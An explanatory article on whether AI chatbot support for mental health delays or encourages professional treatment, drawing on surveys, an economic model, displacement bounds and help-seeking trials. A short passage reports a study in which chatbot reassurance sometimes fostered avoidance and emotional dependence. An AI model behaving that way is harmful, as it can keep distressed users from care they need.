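# Whether easy AI support delays or leads to more intensive mental health care

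## AI support, professional treatment and the gap between them

Low-barrier mental health support is cheap and immediate and needs no referral or appointment. It includes self-help books, telephone helplines, mood-tracking apps and AI chatbots. Higher-intensity care, such as weekly psychotherapy, treatment by a psychiatrist or a hospital stay, takes more of a professional's time. Many people now talk to a chatbot about their distress, and clinicians, researchers and AI companies disagree about how this affects the use of professional treatment. A conversation with a chatbot might lead someone to a therapist they would never otherwise have seen. It might also relieve their distress enough that they put off seeing a therapist for a year or never see one.

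AI support is much easier to get than psychotherapy. A student who lies awake with worry can open ChatGPT at two in the morning and start describing the problem within a minute, free of charge. To see a psychotherapist, she has to find one with a vacancy or ask a doctor for a referral, then wait, perhaps pay, and keep a weekly appointment.

### Three kinds of AI tool

General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions on any subject, and people also talk to them about their troubles. Purpose-built therapy apps deal only with mental health. One of them, Woebot, was the first mental health chatbot tested in a randomised trial, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* (2025). Therabot, a later system from Dartmouth College, uses a generative model to write its replies. Front-door tools only assess people and refer them to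 a service run by humans. For example, people in England can use the chatbot Limbic Access to refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, the public service for anxiety and depression.

A front-door tool is designed to end in a referral, while a general-purpose chatbot normally has no link to any clinic and can at most name one. Yet in polling for Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, 66% of those who had used AI for this purpose said they used general-purpose chatbots, and 29% said they used platforms specific to mental health. Results from a trial of a therapy app may therefore not apply to most people who use AI for mental health support.

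People can also move between kinds of support. After Ash, a purpose-built AI well-being tool, left the British market, researchers asked people where they had since turned for support. The answer options in *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* included ChatGPT, other apps, family doctors, private therapists and no support at all.

### From noticing a problem to attending treatment

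Help-seeking has four steps: recognising a need for help, deciding to seek it, contacting a service, and attending. People drop out at each step, and easy AI support could make them more or less likely to do so.

Someone who has slept badly for two months may describe this to a chatbot and learn that it is consistent with depression. But the conversation may also make him feel better that evening and lead him to conclude that nothing much was wrong. Whether people intend to seek treatment depends a good deal on embarrassment and on what they expect treatment to be like. A chatbot can explain what happens in a first session and let people practice describing their problems, but people who already get patient replies from a chatbot have less reason to look for a therapist.

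The kind of tool matters most when a person contacts a service. A general-purpose chatbot can draft an email to a doctor, but the user still has to send it, whereas a front-door tool completes the referral. People then usually wait weeks for an appointment. Support during that time may help them cope until the appointment, or it may make the appointment seem unnecessary by the time it arrives.

### CBT and the symptom questionnaires

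Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a talking treatment common in research on digital support. Over a short course, often six to twenty sessions, therapist and patient look for the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going, and the patient tries alternatives between sessions. A man who avoids trains for fear of a panic attack might write down what he expects to happen, ride one stop, and compare his prediction with what happened. Because CBT relies on set exercises, developers can put much of it into software. People use this digital CBT alone or with a human guide.

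Researchers and clinics track symptoms with short questionnaires that patients fill in themselves. The PHQ-9, or Patient Health Questionnaire, covers nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks. Patients rate each one from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total of 0 to 27. A total of 5 to 9 is mild, 10 to 14 moderate, 15 to 19 moderately severe, and 20 or more severe. The GAD-7 measures anxiety with seven items scored the same way, for a maximum of 21, and its mild, moderate and severe bands begin at 5, 10 and 15. Shorter versions include the PHQ-8, which omits the item on thoughts of death or self-harm.

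These bands describe how many symptoms a person has and how often. They are not diagnoses, which require a clinical interview, but a score of 10 on either questionnaire is a common threshold for further assessment. A delay matters more at higher scores. Someone with a PHQ-9 score of 6 may well recover without treatment, so postponing an appointment does little harm, but several months without treatment is serious for someone with a score of 22. In stepped care, most people start with a light treatment and move up if they do not improve, and staff use these scores to help decide who moves up.

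### The treatment gap

The treatment gap is the share of people with a mental disorder who get no treatment for it. In *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026), Hao Yu, who studies population medicine at Harvard Medical School, puts the gap in the United States at about half and points to an acute shortage of psychiatrists, especially for children.

The gap looks wider for teenagers in England and Wales. The Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers* reports a survey of nearly 11,000 children aged 13 to 17. Of those with a diagnosis, 53% were receiving no professional help, compared with 71% of those who suspected a condition but had no diagnosis. The conditions include neurodevelopmental ones such as autism, for which psychotherapy is not always the right response, so the percentages overstate how many teenagers need a therapist and don't have one.

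Waiting is the main obstacle in England, where NHS treatment is free. Nearly 1.7 million people there are on waiting lists for mental health care, according to British Medical Association research that Johnston (2026) cites in *AI therapy boom as 41% of Britons turn to ChatGPT for counselling*. The standard for NHS Talking Therapies is that 75% of patients start treatment within six weeks of referral and 95% within eighteen. Waits for specialist teams are often far longer, and people who go private to avoid them often pay £50 or more a session. In the United States, cost is a bigger obstacle from the start, and people who pay privately commonly spend $100 to $200 a session. Some countries have very few specialists. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, a policy brief, puts the number of psychiatrists in Kenya at roughly 100.

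In a Mental Health UK poll of British people who use AI for support, 24% mentioned long waits for care as a reason and 41% mentioned ease of access. The shortage of care also limits how much AI support can keep people from treatment, since some would not have received it anyway. About half of Americans who need care receive none.

### How many people use AI for mental health

*AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* (Hadar Shoval, Refoua and colleagues, 2026), a widely reported Israeli survey of 584 adults who use generative AI, found that 29.3% had turned to it for emotional support or advice on coping. Among those in severe distress, the share was 47.0%. Gawel (2026) rounds the overall share up in the headline *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*. According to a Russian-language report by NEWSru.co.il (2026), *Каждый третий пользователь обращается к ИИ за психологической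 помощью*, the survey was conducted in November 2025 through an online panel of people aged 18 to 70, and it counted a single conversation seeking such help the same as regular use.

The researchers measured distress with the DASS-21, a 21-item questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress. The AI PSYCH Portal's *Cross-Cultural Comparison Dashboard*, a website that presents the same survey, classes scores of 60 to 83 out of 126 as severe and higher scores as extreme. Distress was the strongest predictor of AI use in the study. People with attachment anxiety, who worry about rejection, used AI more, largely because they were more distressed. People with attachment avoidance, who dislike depending on others, used it less than expected for their level of distress. This gives less reason to hope that chatbots will reach people who avoid all kinds of help. But the result is an association at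 one point in time, and the study did not measure whether the conversations helped or harmed anyone.

Other surveys report rates from a few per cent to well over half, and much of the spread comes from who is in the sample. The AI PSYCH Portal describes the Israeli sample as the general population, but the figure is a share of people who already use generative AI, so it doesn't apply to a whole population. A much-cited American figure has the same limitation. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* reports a rate of nearly 49% among people with existing mental health challenges, but according to the AI PSYCH Portal, all 499 people in that sample also used language models.

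The wording of survey questions matters as much. Mental Health UK's headline figure of 37% of UK adults, from a poll of 2,000 people in late 2025, covers any regular or occasional use of a chatbot to support "mental health or wellbeing". Someone who once asked for tips on sleep could fairly say yes. The 41% in Johnston's headline is the share of Britons who *would* use AI for therapy, though the headline reports it as the share who do. At the top of the range, an AXA and Ipsos survey of 19,000 adults in 18 countries put use above 60%, according to Feedbagel's *Survey*.

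Survey estimates differ most sharply for English teenagers. The Youth Endowment Fund found that 25% had used AI chatbots for mental health support in the past year. Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026), in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, found 2.7% among 24,132 students surveyed between February and May 2025. Their students were younger, with a mean age of 14, but they emphasize the difference in how surveys ask the question. Many surveys ask people what they use AI for and list mental health as one option. Okechukwu and colleagues instead asked students where they had gone for mental health support and listed AI alongside other options, including specialist services. A teenager who complains to ChatGPT about a bad day might well select mental health in the first kind of survey but not select AI in the second.

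Use has also been growing so fast that any figure is out of date within months. Okechukwu and colleagues report that the share of Americans aged 12 to 21 who used AI for mental health problems rose from 13.1% in early 2025 to 19.2% that November. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a review in which the share of AI users who turn to it for mental health ranged from 3% to 70%, with a best estimate of 27%. That is close to the Israeli result, and somewhat more than a quarter is a fair working figure for adults who use AI, if a single conversation counts as use.

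Company data are based on what people type rather than what they remember. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated that 0.15% of them is about 1.2 million people a week.

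OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement can shift its estimate substantially. It also says it accepts some false alarms in order to miss fewer real cases. With 800 million users, a detector that wrongly flagged one person in a thousand would produce 800,000 false alarms, while missed cases would make the estimate too low. Even so, the estimate very likely reflects a very large number of people in serious trouble. OpenAI did not report how many of them were already in treatment or later entered it.

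### Two opposed expectations

Some expect easy support to be a first step towards care. A person who has never told anyone about their panic attacks can tell a chatbot without being seen, and may then find it easier to tell a doctor. In Mental Health UK's poll, 24% of users said they used AI partly because they were uncomfortable talking to friends or family. More men than women had used it (42% against 33%), and the charity takes this as a sign that chatbots could reach a group that has traditionally sought help less. The Israeli and American surveys found more use among women and girls, so the finding about men may not apply elsewhere. AI companies can also design their products to direct users to care. OpenAI says it has trained ChatGPT to guide people towards professional care when appropriate.

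Others expect AI support to delay treatment, because relief removes some of the pressure to seek it and a chatbot is always available to provide more. Ynetnews' *Is AI making your crisis worse?* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* of 810 simulated conversations with nine models, which found that empathy and reassurance could sometimes encourage avoidance and emotional dependence, and that the problem built up over a conversation. Because the users were simulated, the study could not observe whether anyone put off seeing a therapist. Secrecy could add to any delay. Most of the young Americans in Yu's survey who used AI for support had told neither a parent nor a doctor, the adults most likely to arrange treatment. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026, in which more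 people said that chatbots hurt those who use them for social and mental health support than said that they help.

Informed observers often hold both views. Laurie Patton, president of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, writes in her letter opening the Academy's volume that using AI to connect draws students further from their peers, but also that many students say it helps them practise being with people.

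The English school survey provides some evidence for both views. Of the 662 students who had used AI for support, 92.1% had also had support from somewhere else and 46.1% had used formal services. Okechukwu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI supplements other help. But the first figure counts talking to a friend as other help, and neither shows whether students used the chatbot or the service first. Nearly two-thirds of the group wanted more support than they had. Fifty-two students had used only AI for support, and the researchers warn that young people who rely only on online sources are harder for conventional services to find.

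## When easy support adds to treatment and when it replaces it

Economists call two services complements if making one available raises use of the other, and substitutes if it lowers it. Cheap flights, for example, are a substitute for long train journeys and a complement to hotels. AI support could be either for psychotherapy. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) use a small economic model to work out when each would happen. They wrote the model to interpret their randomised trial of a therapy app in Mexico, where access to it raised psychotherapy use.

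### The model

One person chooses an amount of AI support, A, and an amount of psychotherapy, T. Three equations describe the choice:

- U = u(H, R)
- H = H(A, T)
- R = R̄ − qA·A − qT·T

Utility, U, is how well off the person is overall. It depends on her mental health, H, and the resources she has left for other parts of her life, R. She wants more of both, but the better her mental health already is, the less a further improvement is usually worth to her. In the model, more AI support or more therapy improves her mental health.

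R is what remains of her total resources, R̄, after she has used both kinds of help. Each unit of AI support uses qA of those resources, and each unit of therapy uses qT. Resources include money, time, attention, privacy and the ability to arrange treatment and keep going with it. A $150 session also takes a free afternoon and the nerve to tell a stranger about panic attacks. A woman with plenty of money may still be short of resources if she is too depressed to phone a clinic. AI support takes less of each resource, so qA is lower than qT.

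She starts therapy if a first session is worth more to her than it costs:

- u_H · H_T > u_R · qT

H_T is how much a session improves her mental health, u_H is how much she values an improvement, and u_R is how much she values the resources the session uses up. Therapy can therefore work well and still not be worth it to her, because it uses too much of her limited resources.

Some evidence suggests that people weigh the two kinds of help against each other. *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* (2025), a study of two demographically distinct populations, found that barriers to one option pushed people towards the other. Affordability was central to whether people intended to see a therapist, and doubts about reliability were the most robust barrier to using AI. The study measured intentions, so it doesn't show what people went on to do.

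### Four possible effects on therapy use

AI support and therapy are substitutes if H_AT, the change in the benefit of a therapy session when someone uses more AI support, is below zero. This could happen if an app teaches the same breathing exercises and thought records as a therapist, so that the early sessions repeat what the person already knows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a first session has a benefit of 12 points for a man who hasn't used the app, and drawbacks of 10, so he goes. If he had used the app for a month first, the benefit would be only 8 points, and he would stay at home.

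AI support can reduce therapy use even if a session would help him just as much as before. If the app makes him feel better, he may value further improvement less (a lower u_H). This is what people mean when they worry that relief removes the pressure to seek treatment.

AI support and therapy are **complements** if H_AT is above zero, meaning that AI support makes each session more useful. Someone who has kept a mood diary and practised describing his problems may get more out of his first hour with a therapist. Suppose a session must be worth at least 10 points to him before he will go. AI support might raise its value from 8 points to 11, so he goes. But he also feels better, which lowers u_H. Angelucci and colleagues point out that complementarity pushes towards more therapy but doesn't guarantee it.

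**A lower personal cost of therapy.** The cost of therapy, which the economists write as qT(H), may fall as mental health improves. A woman who has started sleeping properly will find it easier to book an appointment, travel to it, concentrate for an hour and cope with the emotional demands. But the same improvement also makes therapy less pressing. Suppose a session was worth 8 points to her and cost 10. If the cost drops to 6, she goes if the value drops to 7, but not if it drops to 5. Whether relief brings people into therapy or keeps them out therefore depends on how much each one falls, which can't be determined from theory alone.

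Easy support doesn't change whether some people get therapy, because they would never have gone anyway. If a session has a benefit of 8 points and a burden of 30 for someone, an app is unlikely to make her go, but she now has some support instead of none.

The economists also work out where each effect should show up.

| Effect | Condition | Therapy use | Who is most likely to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
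| Substitutes | H_AT < 0 | Falls | People with mild distress, who may need nothing more than the app |
| Complements | H_AT > 0 | Rises | People with moderate or severe distress |
| Lower personal cost | qT falls as H rises | Rises | People whose personal costs fall most, plausibly those with worse symptoms |
| No change | Therapy costs too much with or without AI | Stays at zero | People with little money, strong stigma or distress too severe to start treatment |

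Complementarity and a reduced burden of therapy both predict more therapy among the more distressed, so they are hard to distinguish in a trial that finds this pattern, as the Mexican one did. The difference matters to app designers because complementarity depends on the app teaching something that therapy builds on, whereas anything that improves sleep or energy might make therapy less of a burden.

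The prediction that substitution happens mainly in mild cases is less certain than the table suggests. It assumes that an app can bring mildly distressed people back to health, after which they don't need a therapist. But the equations also allow for a severely depressed man who gets just enough relief each night to put off calling a doctor. His u_H falls too, even though he is still very unwell.

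The model leaves out several other things that matter for chatbots. It assumes that AI support always improves mental health, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that worsens someone's anxiety by constantly reassuring them. It also assumes that people know how much a session would help when they choose, but a chatbot can change what they believe about therapy or about whether they are ill. Anyone in the model who decides therapy is worthwhile can get an appointment, which is far from true in most countries. And because everything happens at once, the model can't distinguish someone who starts therapy a year late from someone who starts on time.

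### Two flows behind one average

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences considers it unclear whether digital tools mainly lead people to human care or substitute for it. The same tool can do both, for different people. It may lead a shy student who would never have phoned a clinic to seek treatment, while an office worker who was about to book a session may no longer feel the need. A comparison of averages shows only the net effect.

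In an invented example, 150 of 1,000 people would see a therapist within a year without AI support, and 200 would with it. The net gain of 50 could mean that AI support led 50 more people to therapy and replaced it for nobody, or that it led 80 more to therapy and replaced it for 30 others.

Christy and Kowalski (2024), in *Counting Defiers*, sort the people in an experiment into four types according to what each would do with and without the intervention. Economists call them always takers, compliers, defiers and never takers. Applied to the invented example, the four types could have any of these sizes, among others:

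| Type | No displacement | Some displacement | Most possible displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| See a therapist either way (always takers) | 150 | 120 | 0 |
| Brought in by AI support (compliers) | 50 | 80 | 200 |
| Displaced by AI support (defiers) | 0 | 30 | 150 |
| See no therapist either way (never takers) | 800 | 770 | 650 |

In every column, 150 people see a therapist without AI support and 200 see one with it, so a trial would produce the same averages in all three cases. A trial couldn't tell the cases apart because no one can observe the same person both with and without the chatbot. If a woman with access to the chatbot sees no therapist, it may have replaced one she would otherwise have seen, or she might not have seen one anyway.

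Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the tightest limits that such data can place on the share of people an intervention harms. Here, the people harmed are those displaced from therapy, who would see a therapist without AI support but not with it. If p0 is the share who would see a therapist without AI support and p1 is the share who would with it, the displaced share lies between max(0, p0 − p1) and min(p0, 1 − p1).

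The lower limit holds because if fewer people see a therapist with AI support than without it, AI support must have displaced at least the difference. The upper limit holds because displaced people are those who would see a therapist without AI support but don't with it, so there can't be more of them than there are people in the smaller of those two groups. In the example, p0 is 0.15 and p1 is 0.20, so the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is the smaller of 0.15 and 0.80. AI support therefore displaced between 0 and 15% of the 1,000 people.

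A bigger trial would measure p0 and p1 more precisely, but it would not narrow this range. Kallus proves that the limits remain even with infinite data, except in degenerate cases such as a group in which everyone or no one sees a therapist. A rise from 150 to 200 would still mean that AI support brought in at least 50 people. The upper limit is also hard to believe, because for the tool to displace 150 people, everyone who would otherwise have seen a therapist would have to stay away, including those already in treatment.

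Knowing more about people beforehand narrows the range, because the limits apply within each group and then add up. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 people already had an appointment at the start, and that 90 of them would attend without AI support and 95 with it. Only 5 people in this group don't attend when they have the AI, so it can have displaced care for at most 5 of them. Among the other 900, 60 would attend without the AI and 105 with it, so it can have displaced care for at most 60. The upper limit for the whole sample falls from 150 people to 65.

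Splitting the results by severity might instead raise the lower limit on how many people AI support kept from therapy. If 50 of 500 mildly distressed people would see a therapist without AI support and only 30 would with it, then it replaced therapy for at least 20 of them, however many severely distressed people it led to therapy. The model's predictions by severity are useful to test because a study that reports only the overall rise would miss those 20 people.

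Economists often deal with this problem by assuming that there are no defiers. A net gain of 50 would then mean that the tool brought in exactly 50 people and displaced none. That assumption is reasonable for many interventions, but not here, because whether the tool displaces people is the question in dispute.

Christy and Kowalski try to learn about defiers from the experiment itself. In their stylised example, a doctor offers three of six smokers a payment for quitting. Two of those three quit, and so does one of the three without an offer. If the true quit rates match these results, the payment put off none, one or two of the six patients. Of the 20 ways to pick three patients from six, 8 would produce the observed result if there were no defiers, 6 if there were one, and 12 if there were two. Two defiers therefore fit the data best, but the result would have a 60% chance of occurring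 with two defiers and a 40% chance with none. Christy and Kowalski call this kind of evidence weak, and it would not persuade anyone who had good reasons to expect no displacement. Operators of AI services have better options, mainly collecting more information about their users.

All of this depends on knowing p0 and p1, which normally requires a randomised comparison. Comparing chatbot users with non-users isn't enough, because users are more distressed on average and would see therapists at a different rate even without the chatbot.

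### Delay as a lower chance of first contact

Many people whom AI support keeps out of therapy this year will go next year. If everyone who needs care and hasn't yet had it has a 5% chance of making first contact each month, the average wait is 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20 months. If AI support lowers that chance to 4%, the average wait becomes 25 months. People wait five months longer on average, even though no one has decided against treatment and a drop of one percentage point would be hard to notice in any given month.

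In these invented figures, delay looks much like displacement if a study is short. After 12 months, 46% of people with a 5% monthly chance of making contact have done so, against 39% of those with a 4% chance, so a one-year trial would find seven fewer people per hundred in care. After five years the figures are 95% and 91%, and the gap would eventually close if the chances stayed the same for long enough. A study that finds fewer people in therapy after a few months therefore can't show whether the others have given up on it or will come later.

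How long the effect lasts matters as much as its size. Many people use a mental health app for a few weeks and then stop. If the monthly chance of starting treatment drops to 4% for only six months and then returns to 5%, the average wait rises by one month, to about 21. A delay long enough to worry clinicians requires either a lasting habit of turning to the chatbot or a large effect during use.

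AI support can also help people start treatment sooner. If it raises someone's monthly chance of starting from 5% to 6%, the average wait falls to just under 17 months. An equal drop in the chance would lengthen the wait by more than this rise shortens it. If AI support lowered the chance to 4% for half of its users and raised it to 6% for the rest, the average chance would start out unchanged, but the average wait would rise slightly, to nearly 21 months.

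Researchers who study treatment delay use the same approach with real data. *Treatment rates and delays for mental and substance use disorders* (Birrell, Prior and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey of 15,893 Australians aged 16 to 85. Interviewers asked people how old they were when their symptoms began and when they first consulted a doctor or other professional about them. The study modelled the chance of first contact year by year, so higher odds of contact mean a shorter delay.

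Among people with mood disorders such as depression, 33% sought help within a year of their first symptoms, compared with 15% of people with anxiety disorders. The median delay for those who eventually sought help was 3 years for mood disorders and 11 years for anxiety disorders. These figures depend on people remembering when their symptoms began, sometimes decades later. Seeing a family doctor counted as seeking help, so psychotherapy may have come later or not at all. The survey ran from 2020 to 2022, almost entirely before the release of ChatGPT, so long delays were normal before chatbots. AI support could shorten these delays considerably, but it could also lengthen them.

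The Australian figures also show that assuming a constant monthly chance of seeking help is too simple. If 15% of people with anxiety disorders made contact every year, half would have done so after a little over four years. The real delays are much longer, so the yearly rate of contact must drop after the first year. Perhaps the people most willing to seek help go early, and those who remain are more reluctant. Or perhaps individuals get used to their symptoms and become less likely to seek help. In that case, a chatbot that helps someone cope for the first year could delay her treatment by more than a year, because she would then be less inclined to go. The rates from Birrell and colleagues can't distinguish the two explanations on their own.

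### Harmless and harmful substitution

Whether replacing therapy with AI support harms a person depends on whether they still need care. If a man feels low after a break-up, talks to a chatbot for a month and recovers, he loses nothing by cancelling his therapy appointment, and someone else can have it.

| | Need met | Need remains |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses higher-intensity care** | Treatment works, or the person would have recovered anyway | Treatment fails, is inadequate or ends too early |
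| **Does not use it** | The person recovers without it. If AI support displaced the treatment, the substitution is harmless | The person stays unwell and untreated. If AI support displaced treatment that would have helped, the substitution is harmful |

Many people recover without treatment. *Remission in Depression and Associated Factors at Different Assessment Times*, a study of primary care patients in Chile, cites a 2014 meta-analysis of patients whose depression had not been diagnosed. About a quarter were in remission within three months, a third within six months and half within a year. If the 30 displaced people in the invented example were like these patients, about 15 would still be depressed after a year. The true number is probably higher, because people who were on their way to a therapist are likely to be more unwell than people whose depression no one had noticed.

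Those recovery rates also make it easy to give a chatbot too much credit. Half of its depressed users might be better after a year even if it did nothing for them. Judging early is also risky. After three months, three-quarters of the patients in the meta-analysis still had depression, and some who would recover looked the same as others who would not. Feeling better on the evening of a conversation is even weaker evidence. A PHQ-9 score some months later would be a much better guide to whether someone still needs care.

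Some people in treatment may not need it. Richard Frank, a health economist who contributed to the Academy's volume, notes that a significant share of those who use mental health services neither meet the criteria for a diagnosis nor report significant impairment. If AI support drew some of them away, therapy use would fall without necessarily harming anyone's health. But a few of them might be well because of their treatment and would relapse without it.

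The opposite problem, too little effective treatment, is far larger. In *Effective Treatment for Mental and Substance Use Disorders in 21 Countries*, Vigo, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed data from nearly 57,000 people and found that only 6.9% of those with a disorder received effective treatment for it. Part of this shortfall comes from people who never seek help. But the University of British Columbia, where Vigo works, also reports a significant drop-off between first contact with the health system, such as a visit to a family doctor, and effective treatment.

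The number of people who enter care is a poor measure of benefit because the care they receive may not help. If 50 more people see a doctor because of a chatbot, those who get nothing useful from the visit have gained little. Someone who leaves ineffective treatment because of a chatbot may be no worse off in the short run, but she also loses contact with a professional who could have changed the treatment or referred her to a specialist. The case that matters most is a person who would have had effective treatment, stays away because the chatbot brings some relief, and is still ill a year later.

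## What keeps people from professional help and what changes it

Shortages and prices explain part of the treatment gap. But opening more services doesn't guarantee that more people will use them (Bora, Biswal and colleagues, 2026, *Interventions to improve mental health help-seeking attitudes, intentions and behaviors*). People also have their own reasons for staying away, and AI support could weaken some of these and strengthen others.

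### Which barriers a chatbot could lower

Some people don't think they need treatment. They blame work for months of poor sleep, or don't know that what they feel is a recognised condition. A chatbot can help them see the problem, but only if they describe it, and someone who thinks nothing is wrong may just ask for tips on sleeping.

Many others know that something is wrong and want to deal with it themselves. *Research Review*, a meta-analysis of help-seeking among college students, lists a preference for self-management among the main barriers, along with lack of time and no perceived need. Young people strongly want autonomy, according to research cited in *Do Online Mental Health Services Improve Help-Seeking for Young People?* (Kauer, Mangan and Sanci, 2014). The preference for self-management is the barrier that a chatbot is most likely to strengthen, because using one is a way of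 coping alone. Someone who has tried two self-help books without success might give up on them and phone a clinic, but a chatbot can always suggest another exercise.

Stigma makes people embarrassed to describe their problems to another person and reluctant to be someone who sees a psychiatrist. A chatbot largely removes the embarrassment while they are using it, and Kauer and colleagues expect the privacy of online services to help for the same reason. The reluctance to be a patient remains, and it may grow if people can get support without becoming one.

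Not knowing where to go is the barrier that software seems best suited to remove. A chatbot can explain the difference between a psychologist and a psychiatrist, list local clinics and describe how to register with one, if its information is correct. It can also point out cheaper services, but it can't pay for them or free up time for appointments. A free chatbot may also make a $150 session seem more expensive.

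People also fear what will happen if they ask for help. *Effectiveness of a Mental Health Service Navigation Website (Link) for Young Adults* (Sanci, Kauer and colleagues, 2019) mentions fears of being judged and of breaches of confidentiality. Others worry that an employer will find out, or that talking about suicide will put them in hospital against their will. A chatbot can explain the rules on confidentiality, which are often more reassuring than people expect. But some of these fears are realistic. LGBTQ+ people in China, for example, may expect prejudice from professionals, few of whom are trained to work with them.

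Researchers know less about what helps people seek treatment. According to a review cited in *Internet-Based Interventions to Promote Mental Health Help-Seeking in Elite Athletes* (Gulliver, Griffiths and colleagues, 2012), good past experiences and encouragement from others may make it easier. A chatbot can offer encouragement too, but it can't drive anyone to an appointment or notice a month later that they never went. If a person confides only in a chatbot, no friend or parent knows to do these things either.

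### From attitude to intention to appointment

Several of the tools designed to increase help-seeking draw on the theory of planned behaviour, developed by the psychologist Icek Ajzen. In this theory, what people do depends on what they intend to do, and intention depends on three beliefs. It is often written as a weighted sum:

- I = wA·A + wN·N + wC·C

I is the intention, for example to see a therapist. A is the person's attitude to doing so, N is what she thinks other people would approve of or do themselves, and C is how able she feels to do it. The weights show how much each one matters, and researchers estimate them from surveys. A student may be convinced that therapy works and know that her friends would approve, yet have little intention of going because she can't imagine making the phone call.

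Sanci and colleagues designed the Link website around this theory. They included facts about mental health, stories from other young people to influence norms, and descriptions of what to expect from each service. They expected better attitudes and a greater sense of control to strengthen intentions, which would then increase use of services.

Other theories give more weight to circumstances. According to *A systematic review of help-seeking interventions* (Gulliver, Griffiths and colleagues, 2012), Andersen's behavioural model includes people's resources, such as money and access to care, as well as their beliefs and how ill they are. The economic model of Angelucci and colleagues also takes people's circumstances into account.

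*AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* examined which beliefs are associated with intending to use each kind of help. In April and May 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,155 students at an American university and 651 American adults. Participants rated AI and human therapists on twelve points, including emotional support, affordability and privacy, and rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they intended to use each one regularly for their mental health. The researchers ran LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors, on many subsamples and relied only on predictors that it kept in at least 80% of the subsamples.

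Among the adults, the belief that AI offers emotional support was the strongest predictor of intention to use it. Those who rated AI one standard deviation higher on emotional support scored about 11 points higher on intention, other beliefs being equal. Ease of access did not reliably predict intention in either sample. Low price predicted it only among students, where it was associated with a slightly weaker intention. Price and access may still matter, but nearly everyone can get a chatbot cheaply at any hour, so they can't explain much of the difference between people who want to use one and people who don't.

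People who worried about privacy with AI were more inclined to see a therapist. Adults who felt that social norms discouraged therapy were more inclined to use AI. About 30% of the adults, but only 10% of the students, chose "therapist substitute" as one of the roles AI plays in mental health support. The researchers suggest that students with a campus counselling service combine it with AI, while other adults have to choose between AI and therapy. That is plausible, but a single survey can't establish it. The evidence on stigma is unclear because the abstract reports no difference in stigma between AI and therapists, while the results section reports more for therapists.

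Many people who intend to get help never do, which researchers call the intention–behaviour gap. A man may decide on Sunday night to call a clinic, find the line busy on Monday, and feel well enough by Wednesday to drop the idea. Or he may get through and learn that the wait is four months. A chatbot that strengthens someone's intention to see a therapist may therefore have no effect on whether they see one.

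### Five trials of digital tools

Five randomised trials tested digital tools meant to get young people to seek help. The tools offered information that chatbots now give, though none was a chatbot.

On Link, users chose their main problem from a list, rated how badly it affected them and said whether they preferred help in person, by phone or online. The website then recommended three services from a directory of 31. *Effects of a Mobile and Web App (Thought Spot) on Mental Health* (Wiljer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) tested an app that showed students nearby services on a map, with reviews by other students.

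*A multicomponent digital intervention to promote help-seeking for mental health problems* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested a programme for LGBTQ+ young adults in China. Participants watched a 15-minute video about seeking help, discussed it in a small online group with a facilitator, and received a brochure.

The two earlier tools were simpler. Costin, Mackinnon and colleagues (2009) emailed people links to short pages about depression and its treatment once a week for three weeks (*Health e-Cards as a Means of Encouraging Help Seeking for Depression*). In their athlete trial, Gulliver and colleagues compared three sets of web pages: one on mental health and stigma, one with feedback on the athlete's own symptoms, and one that only listed sources of help.

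| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Last follow-up | Intentions to seek help | Help actually sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanci and colleagues (Link) | 413 Australians aged 18 to 25 | Their usual ways of seeking help | 3 months | No clear difference for professional help | Less professional help with Link, but many answers missing |
| Wiljer and colleagues (Thought Spot) | 481 Canadian students aged 17 to 29 | A pamphlet on mental health services | 6 months | Similar rise in both groups | No significant difference |
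| Han and colleagues | 144 LGBTQ+ adults aged 18 to 29 with symptoms and no professional help in the past year | Same format, on sleep, diet and exercise | 3 months | Greater rise with the programme | No difference |
| Costin and colleagues | 348 Australians aged 19 to 24 | Emails on other health topics | 3 weeks after the emails | Similar rise in all groups | No difference |
| Gulliver and colleagues | 59 elite athletes | No intervention | 3 months | No significant difference | No significant difference |

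The trial by Han and colleagues is the clearest example of the gap between intending to seek help and seeking it. After a month, intentions to seek help were higher in the programme group than in the comparison group, by 0.17 points for emotional problems and 0.19 points for suicidal thoughts on a four-point scale. Both differences lasted to three months, yet the two groups had sought almost exactly the same amount of help. Attitudes to professionals did not improve either. The questionnaire also covered seeking help from friends, so some of the new intentions may have been to talk to them. Both groups received the same directory of services, which would have made any effect on the use of services harder to detect.

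In two of the other trials, intentions to seek help rose in every group. Costin and colleagues found a rise even among people whose emails were about meningococcal disease and party drugs. Answering questions about depression may have made participants think about getting help, or their intentions may have risen anyway. A chatbot company's report that its users had become more willing to see a therapist would therefore mean little without a comparison group.

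The intentions also remained weak even after rising. In both trials, people rated how likely they were to turn to each kind of professional from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 7 ("extremely likely"). By the end, the average rating in every group was between about 3.1 and 3.4, below the midpoint of 4. Averaging across professionals understates the intentions of someone who plans to see only her family doctor, but the low ratings make it less surprising that so few people went.

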